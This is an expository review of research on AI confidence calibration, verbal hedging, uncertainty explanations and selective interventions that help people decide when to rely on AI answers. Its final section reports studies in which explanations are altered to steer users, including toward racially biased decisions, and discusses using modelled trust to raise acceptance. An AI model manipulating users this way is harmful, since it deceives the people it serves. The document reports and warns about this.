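Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is correct. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, half of them with 90% confidence and half with 60%. It is calibrated if 45 answers in the first group and 30 in the second are right. If only 35 in the first group are right, the AI is overconfident by 20 points there. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages these gaps and weights each by its share of the answers:

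$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 0 = 10 \text{ points}$$

Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help users decide which answers to reject. This happens, for example, when an AI that is right 75% of the time attaches "75%" to every answer. To be useful, confidence has to be lower on wrong answers than on correct ones. Researchers often measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

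Two hypothetical displays each cover 1,000 AI answers, 900 of them correct, and mark some as doubtful. The first marks 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. The second marks 30% of each group.

| | First display | Second display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers marked | 60 | 30 |
| Correct answers marked | 90 | 270 |
| Marked answers that are correct | 60% | 90% |
| Unmarked answers that are correct | 95% | 90% |

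The second display contains no information, so a user who responds to it is doubting answers at random. The first is informative, but most of the answers it marks are correct, as with a critic's false alarms, so a mark is a better reason to check an answer than to reject it.

### How well current models judge their own answers

The 2026 evidence varies a lot by task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each, which had to be at least 50%. The model then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its estimates ranked successes above failures with an AUC of 0.714, which is respectable given that it had already excluded every problem it rated below 50%.

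Other models did worse on a more mundane task in *Blind Spots* (2026), which asked them to predict whether they would complete jobs in a computer's command line. All of them were overconfident, GLM-5.2 by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 on one set of tasks. On a harder set, every model lowered its predictions, but by less than its success rate fell.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gives figures for several current models reading values from charts.

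| Model | Average stated confidence | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |

Someone who compared the models' stated confidence would trust Gemini more than Fable 5, although Gemini made about five times as many errors. GPT-5.6-sol looks well calibrated on average, but the average doesn't show whether it was less confident on the few charts it misread. Sánchez reports that in a harder test, which required finding evidence scattered through a folder of financial documents, models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. This finding deserves some caution because several of the paper's conclusions depend on how the grading software scored the answers.

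An AI's stated confidence can even be higher when it is wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models infer a writer's age from the style of a text. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. The task is unusual, and the result doesn't support conclusions about medicine or law. But it does mean developers can't assume that a confidence score that works on one kind of question will work on another.

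### What readers infer from an explanation

Even if a model's internal confidence is informative, its prose may not convey it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap in experiments with 301 people. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice exam questions, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, or trivia, answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers took the models' confidence from token probabilities, which participants did not see.

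In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models wrote by default. On the exam questions, people overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 on the exam questions and 0.78 on the trivia, while people's estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60 on all three sets. Under the same assumptions as before, these AUCs correspond to a discrimination (d′) of roughly 1 for the models and a third of that for their readers.

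Steyvers and colleagues suggest two causes. Developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer detailed, convincing explanations. Once a model has committed to an answer, it may also write whatever text best fits that answer.

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. They began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Long explanations by GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, and short ones had 34. A third version contained only the answer and the statement of certainty.

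People were less confident when the wording was less certain, as one would hope, but their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so the hedging was often misplaced.

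Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed responses from their second experiment to see what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the responses where the two happened to match, such as when an unsure explanation accompanied a low-confidence answer or a somewhat sure one accompanied a medium-confidence answer. In this selection, people's estimates were much closer to the models' real accuracy, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read the default explanations.

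This is good evidence that matched wording conveys useful information, although no participant used a system that hedged consistently. People who did might learn to take its hedges more seriously, or they might stop noticing them.

The better estimates did not lead to better decisions. On the exam questions, where participants also chose an answer themselves, their accuracy did not improve in the matched selection. This is again the problem of error recovery, because they knew too little to correct an answer they doubted. When they overrode the model in either experiment, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

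### Hedging in words

Phrases that a developer might well treat as synonyms can have very different effects on reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer 52% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of the time with "I'm pretty confident it's". With "I'm not sure, maybe it's", they relied on it 4% of the time.

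*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the main early test of hedges in realistic answers. It asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong. One group saw answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Everyone could search the web. The results below are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and questions.

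| | Agreed with the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects, which were not significant. The paper concludes that the precise language matters. That may be true, but a direct comparison of the two kinds of hedge found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges).

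The hedges in this experiment contained no information. The researchers had chosen at random which answers to hedge, so correct answers got as many as wrong ones. An exploratory analysis lets one calculate both acceptance rates within each group:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, answer without hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answer with hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
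| General group, answer without hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| General group, answer with hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Within each group, a hedge mainly made people more suspicious of an answer and did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the first-person group, d′, which measures that ability, was about 1.3 with or without a hedge. In the general group, it fell from 1.2 without a hedge to 0.9 with one. Under the break-even rule, adding a first-person hedge to an answer helps only if the AI is right less than 74% of the time. For a general hedge, the threshold is 57%.

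The comparison between groups is more encouraging. People who never saw a hedge accepted 88.5% of correct answers and 67.0% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.8. The first-person group did better, even on answers without a hedge. Seeing occasional hedges may have made people more careful in general. They reported searching the web more often for hedged answers than for others (34.1% against 23.0%), but overall they did not search significantly more than the group that saw no hedges. If the improvement is real, it came from people checking answers, as with cognitive forcing, because they could not have learned from the hedges which answers were wrong.

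### Disclaimers, highlighting and implicit answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three designs with ordinary GPT-4o answers in an experiment with 400 people. The first added the same reminder to every answer, telling users to verify the information. The second highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability, in red below about 37% and in pink between about 37% and 61%. The third left out the final answer and gave only an argument that implied it. This third design doesn't show uncertainty and is closer to the partial explanations used in cognitive forcing.

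Each person answered two hard law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw the advice and answered again. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice. The table shows the results for the law-school questions, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The wrong-acceptance rates and the last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

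| | Correct-acceptance rate | Wrong-acceptance rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced acceptance of wrong answers. They also seem to have reduced acceptance of correct ones, by 14 points for highlighting and 8 for implicit answers, though neither drop was significant. If those drops are real, highlighting helps only when the AI is right in fewer than 56% of its disagreements with the user, and implicit answers help only when it is right in fewer than 70%.

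Surprisingly, the disclaimer did best. It was the only design that significantly improved the ratio between the two acceptance rates (p = 0.04), and both rates moved in the right direction.

This result seems at least as likely to be due to chance as to a real effect. A disclaimer on every answer can't show which answers are wrong, so it could only have worked by making people read more carefully. But people who saw it spent about as much time on the advice as people who saw ordinary answers. The ratio also did not improve in the bean task. Each group's law-school results come from about 170 decisions on just two questions, and the researchers tested many differences.

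In the bean task, implicit answers, in which the AI left the last step of its calculation to the reader, had the largest effect. The share of people who moved at all towards good advice (advice that would have improved their estimate) fell from 91% to 67%, and towards bad advice from 85% to 57%. Many people evidently ignored the advice instead of doing the sum.

Highlighting was the least popular design. People rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary answers, and said it gave them less confidence. But on the law-school questions, their confidence in their own answer rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the AI than when they decided correctly (p = 0.03). These results may be due to the signal itself, since a red word is one that the model might have replaced with another, which has little to do with whether the argument is sound.

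### Explaining where the uncertainty comes from

If the AI gives only a percentage or a hedge, the user has to guess why it is uncertain. An explanation could include the reason, for example by quoting two sources that disagree. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method that generates such explanations when given a claim and two or three passages of evidence.

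CLUE starts by measuring how uncertain the model is. It takes the model's probabilities for three verdicts (the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither) and calculates their entropy:

$$u = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is low when one verdict dominates and high when the probabilities are close together. Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give an entropy of 0.39, while 40%, 35% and 25% give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three verdicts.

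CLUE then finds the passages behind the uncertainty. Language models have components called attention heads, which determine how strongly each word influences the processing of others. CLUE picks the last-layer head that matters most to the verdict and uses its weights to find phrases in the claim and the evidence that the model has linked. A second model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE then adds the three strongest pairs to a prompt for the original model to give its verdict and explain how these agreements and conflicts affect its certainty. A variant also increases the model's attention to the chosen phrases as it writes.

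To test whether the explanations were faithful, Sun and colleagues inserted words into the input and measured how much each one changed the entropy. A faithful explanation should mention the influential words more often. Explanations from an ordinary prompt mentioned them slightly less often than other words (correlations from −0.03 to −0.13). With CLUE, the correlations were zero or positive, but no higher than 0.10. The explanations also covered less than half of the phrase pairs that the prompt had told the model to discuss.

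Twelve people then ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims: one from an ordinary prompt and one from each version of CLUE. Sun and colleagues report that people ranked CLUE's explanations first about twice as often as the ordinary ones, with CLUE first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68%. The percentages suggest that they counted both versions of CLUE together, in which case random rankings would put CLUE first 67% of the time. They report that average ranks favoured CLUE as well, so there may be a real preference, but a small one.

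### Testing the explanations on users

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these explanations help people decide when to follow an AI. Its 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a verdict from the language model Qwen2.5-14B, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents they could click to open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the uncertainty, produced with CLUE and lightly edited. Another read an ordinary explanation of the verdict, and a third read none. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

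| | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |
| Explanation of verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |

How often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.16), although Warren and colleagues had expected the explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance. The groups were also about equally good at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. The explanations of uncertainty may have made people slightly warier, but that could be chance. Wariness also carried little risk in this experiment, because a person who doubted a correct verdict only asked for more research and did not commit to a wrong answer.

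One of the explanations wrongly reported a conflict between its sources. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI correctly judged this false, with 31% certainty. One of its two documents stated that a professor did *not* say a windmill will "never generate" the energy invested in it. The explanation cited this sentence as contradicting the claim, then cited a fragment of the same sentence, without the "not", as agreeing with it. Some participants found explanations in this group contradictory and confusing.

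The 31% is also misleading, because few users would guess what it means. It comes from entropy, probably on a scale from 0% for a coin toss to 100% for complete certainty. On that scale, 31% means that the model gave its verdict of "false" a probability of about 81%. The 31% can't be the probability of "false" itself, because there were only two possible verdicts and the model would then have chosen "true".

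Users respond to the certainty percentages an AI gives. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among correct and wrong verdicts, which meant the percentage couldn't help people tell which verdicts were correct. People still followed the AI on 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of decisions, compared with 52% for the explanation and 31% for the certainty percentage. Almost two-thirds of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. In the 2025 experiment with links to sources, by contrast, most people never clicked. Checking took little effort in this study because the documents were on the same page and the researchers had told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable. Participants also had little else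 to do. In a pilot, people had concentrated so much on the evidence that they ignored the AI, and the researchers changed the task to prevent this.

Both kinds of explanation made people open fewer documents. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Opening fewer documents did no measurable harm. Some participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by comparing an explanation with the evidence. Similarly, people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation contradicted itself. Opening fewer documents would be riskier if the explanation misquoted one that the reader then didn't open.

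All three groups had both the evidence and the percentage, so the experiment can't show what effect either one had. It is quite possible that explanations of uncertainty would help people who have no evidence to look at, but without evidence the explanations would be hard to check.

### Confident errors

A display of uncertainty cannot warn users about errors the model makes with high confidence. For example, the model may give the same wrong diagnosis for the misleading heart trace in every sample, and the resulting high percentage would make an already plausible explanation more persuasive.

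*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports such errors in a trivia tournament. Teams drawn from 23 experienced players worked with AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, each team first agreed on its own answer and then saw answers from two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team had correctly answered nitrogen. One AI agreed, with 87% confidence, and the other answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The second AI's reasoning was fine, but it had made an arithmetic error.

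The team kept its answer, but the scores would have misled it. In general, when players and the AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's stated confidence worked about as well as chance. Users most need the score when they disagree with the AI, because otherwise they have no decision to make. These disagreements also include an unusually large share of the AI's confident mistakes, since knowledgeable people tend to object when an answer is wrong. A score can therefore look good over all questions but fail when users and the AI disagree. The tournament used questions written to be hard for AI, and newer models may do better.

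Percentages may still be worth showing, because people in Cohen and colleagues' small study of visual puzzles recovered from errors better when given them. But in the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, people followed wrong verdicts even when shown a low confidence score.

### Constant hedging

A developer who doesn't trust the model's confidence could make it hedge every answer. Every error would then carry a warning, but users couldn't tell from the hedges which answers were more likely to be wrong. They might also stop reading the hedges, as Bo and colleagues warn about their own disclaimer. Their participants saw it four times in about ten minutes, which is too short a test to show whether its effect would last.

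If users do keep responding to hedges, hedging an accurate AI's answers leads them to reject many correct ones. Suppose an AI answers 950 of 1,000 medical questions correctly, and people react to its hedges as they did in the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues. Putting a general hedge on every answer would stop people from accepting about 8 wrong answers but make them reject about 111 correct ones. With first-person hedges, the figures would be about 4 and 29. To justify the general hedge, accepting a wrong answer would have to be roughly 15 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, and to justify the first-person hedge, about 7 times. Wrong answers may well be that harmful for some medical questions, but not for most of what people ask a chatbot.

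## Intervening only when it is needed

A user who has to pause or write a justification for every AI answer spends most of that effort on answers that were right. A system can avoid this by intervening only when a signal, or trigger, suggests that the AI may be wrong or that the user is about to accept its answer uncritically.

Suppose someone makes 100 decisions with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and an intervention adds 20 seconds to each decision where it is used. Suppose also that half of the AI's ten errors are among the 20 answers it is least confident about.

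| | Every answer | 20 least confident answers | 20 random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 33 min 20 s | 6 min 40 s | 6 min 40 s |
| Errors reached | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Time per error reached | 200 s | 80 s | 200 s |
| AI's accuracy on these answers | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The selective version takes a fifth of the time and appears for half of the AI's errors, though the person may still accept the wrong answer. If the AI's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were correct, using it to choose when to intervene would do no better than choosing at random.

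The last row matters because of the break-even rule. In the nutrition experiment, forcing gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right, so it helped overall only if the AI was right less than 79% of the time. If people responded the same way here, forcing on all 1,000 answers would lead to 26 fewer right decisions, while forcing on only the 200 least confident would lead to 2 more. The trigger would therefore make a harmful intervention roughly neutral.

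### Low confidence

The assumption about errors is realistic for at least one system. In the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain and colleagues had an AI rate each of 1,918 sentences up to 50 times, and measured its confidence as the share of usable ratings that agreed with the majority. When confidence was 62% or lower, the system replaced the AI's rating with the majority verdict of several people.

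| | Accuracy on all sentences | Accuracy on the 280 least confident |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with low-confidence sentences sent to people | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, but people also saw quotations | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People did worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences it was unsure about, so the combination did better than either alone. These figures imply that those 280 sentences, 15% of the total, contained 47% of the AI's errors. People never saw the AI's verdict on these sentences, so they couldn't simply accept it.

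The gains may be somewhat overstated. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. Raters from earlier rounds could also take part in the round with quotations, so practice may explain some of that round's advantage. In a later round with more practised raters, routing without any assistance reached 90.3% accuracy.

A follow-up found much less benefit on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing between people and GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long texts, factual claims and deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, people alone 49.9%, and routing reached 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance. Even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%, because people were right and the AI wrong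 on 8.9% of the questions.

Confidence was least useful on the deception tasks, where it separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The deception tasks included the only set of questions on which people did slightly better than the AI. Cohen and colleagues got a better result on visual puzzles by keeping the AI's answer only when its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, but they calculated this from existing responses rather than testing it on new participants.

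Even well-timed help may not work. On the low-confidence questions, Xu and colleagues showed some people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

A system that is unsure can withhold its prediction or show it with a warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two under British discrimination law, using lending as one example. Lenders often have less complete records on people from groups they used to exclude, so predictions about them are less certain. If the system withholds uncertain predictions, these applicants face slower decisions that depend more on the individual loan officer. Warnings would also appear mostly on these groups'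 applications, but the officer would still have the prediction, so the paper argues that warnings are easier to defend legally. It does not settle whether warnings improve decisions.

### Disagreement and stakes

Another possible trigger is a difference between the user's first answer and the AI's. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) found that people whose first answer matched the AI's almost always kept it, so users still have a choice to make mainly when the answers differ.

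One of their tasks had two options per question. People working alone were right 67% of the time, and the AI was right 71% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 43% of questions, and the AI would be right on only 55% of those, so disagreement is a useful trigger for intervening. But on a third of the AI's errors, the person would have made the same mistake, and there would be no intervention. The real share is probably higher, because questions that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The junior doctor who had already thought of a heart attack, for example, would get no warning. People would also have to answer every question themselves first, which takes time.

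The worse it is to accept a wrong answer, the more confident the AI must be before the system can skip the intervention. The break-even rule gives the confidence below which the system should intervene. With the nutrition figures, this threshold is 79% if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, and 95% if it is five times as bad. The rule works only if the AI's confidence is calibrated.

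Raees and Papangelis note that people already overrely less when a right answer is worth much more to them. A trigger based on stakes may therefore be most useful when someone else would suffer from a mistake.

### The user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason based their main interventions on participants' trust in the AI. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, each making 30 decisions with an AI. For each decision, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

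Trust predicted both kinds of reliance error. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. (These figures and those below cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.)

When trust was 4 or lower, the adaptive system showed a short explanation supporting the AI's answer. When trust was above 8, it showed a counter-explanation with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. In the final experiment, 60 people answered science questions with Llama 3.1, a small language model, and half of them used the adaptive version.

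| When trust was low or high | Ordinary AI | Adaptive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of both error rates, low and high trust together | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Right final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The third row is the most informative because it shows that the sum of the two errors fell, so people got better at following the AI when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. If the explanations had only made distrustful people more accepting and trusting people warier, they could have reduced one error while increasing the other. In earlier experiments with a simulated AI, the sum also fell when low trust and high trust were considered separately.

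Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate overall, and constant counter-explanations did not help as much as occasional ones. A forced ten-second pause when people's trust was high also reduced overreliance, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

These results come from groups of 20 or 30 people. Moments of low trust are also hard to compare across groups, because an explanation can change how much a person trusts the AI on later questions. Those moments may therefore involve different people and questions in each group.

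A real system would also have to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods, using information such as the AI's recent accuracy. None scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of relevant moments the system finds. A system would score 0.5 if, for example, half its alarms were false and it missed half of the relevant moments. Tracking users' behavior may work better than estimating their trust. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that a person's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout a study but had little connection with personality. A system could therefore start with no assumptions about its users and learn which of them need more help.

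High trust is also appropriate when the AI is accurate. The simulated AI was right 64% or 71% of the time. If an AI were right 95% of the time, most counter-explanations would be arguments against correct answers, and the users who saw them would be those who had judged the AI accurately.

### Learning which help to show

Instead of choosing a trigger by hand, designers can let software learn one. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a task in which people chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. Reinforcement learning finds out which action earns the highest reward in each situation, or state. Here, five facts defined the state:

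| Fact | Possible values |
|---|---|
| User's need for cognition (willingness to do optional mental work) | Low or high |
| What the question turns on | Intensity, goal, safety or medical condition |
| AI's answer | Right or wrong |
| User's record on questions of this type | Weak or strong |
| User's score on three questions at the start | Low or high |

This gives 4 × 2⁴ = 64 states. In each one, the software could take one of four actions: offer no help, show only an explanation, show a recommendation with an explanation, or let the user click to see both. The reward was

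$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda d$$

where *p* is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly, *d* is 1 if they later answer a related question correctly without AI, and *λ* sets the weight on learning. The software estimated the value *Q* of each action *a* in each state *s* by repeatedly applying

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

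Here *s′* is the state at the next question, *α* is the size of each correction, and *γ* is the weight on future rewards. One policy, or set of rules, was designed only for immediate accuracy (*λ* = 0, *γ* = 0), so its *Q* estimates how often people in a given state answer correctly with a given kind of help. Another policy was designed for learning (*λ* = 1, *γ* = 0.99). The data came from 142 people who had each made 24 decisions with randomly assigned help, which gives only about 13 decisions for each combination of state and action.

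In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy policy led to significantly more correct decisions than always showing a recommendation and explanation. Some groups of users also did better than the AI alone. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI. In the second, people with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

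Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from the learning policy than from the accuracy policy, but not detectably more than from always seeing recommendations and explanations. The second experiment found no significant difference in learning between the policies. People with a low need for cognition learned more when they saw only explanations than when they also saw recommendations, but they also overrelied more, so thinking harder about a misleading explanation evidently doesn't protect people from it.

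The accuracy results have a serious limitation, which comes from the third fact in the table. Buçinca and colleagues call this fact the AI's uncertainty, but they set it according to whether the AI was right, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The accuracy policy mostly showed recommendations when the AI was right and withheld them when it was wrong. The policy would be unnecessary in a real system with that information, because with two options the system could switch to the other answer. The experiments therefore show how much a nearly perfect trigger could help, and a trigger based on real confidence scores would help less.

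### Errors that trigger nothing

A confidence trigger misses every error the AI makes confidently. In the fact-checking study, 53% of the AI's errors were on sentences above the threshold, so they went through without a human check. If the AI confidently mistakes pericarditis for a heart attack, a small change to the threshold won't help. Checking a random sample of confident answers would catch a few of these errors, but based on the figures in the first table, finding each one would take an average of 320 seconds, compared with 80 seconds among the least confident answers.

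Users may also take a missing warning as approval. Some extra trust would be justified, since in the example with 100 decisions the AI is right on 94% of the unmarked answers, compared with 90% overall. But if they stop checking unmarked answers, they will accept all five errors among them.

The 2024 experiment on hedges by Kim, Liao and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. People who saw hedges on other answers accepted no larger a share of the unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge, so a missing hedge did not seem to make wrong answers more convincing. However, participants saw only eight answers, and the hedges were random. Someone who has used reliable warnings for months might well respond differently.

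### Using trust to raise acceptance

A company that wants people to accept more answers could also use software that adapts explanations to a user's trust. Half of Srinivasan and Thomason's design gives doubtful users more reasons to agree, and a company could keep that half and drop the counter-explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against manipulative uses and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust.

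Li and Yin (2024) showed in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this kind of steering can easily work in either direction. They trained a model to predict how people respond to explanations that score how much each fact or word contributed to the AI's answer, using data from only 42 to 80 people for each of four tasks. They then altered the scores to push people towards a chosen decision, without changing the AI's recommendation.

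Explanations altered to steer people toward the decision most likely to be correct made them more accurate in three of the four tasks. Explanations altered to steer people toward a biased decision, such as predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not, made their decisions less fair on at least one measure in most of the tasks. People rated both kinds of altered explanation as just as transparent and useful as the genuine ones, so users' ratings would not reveal which way a system was steering them. Measuring how often users accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones could expose a system that increases both, but an outside tester would need to know which answers were wrong and see the explanations shown to users at each level of trust.
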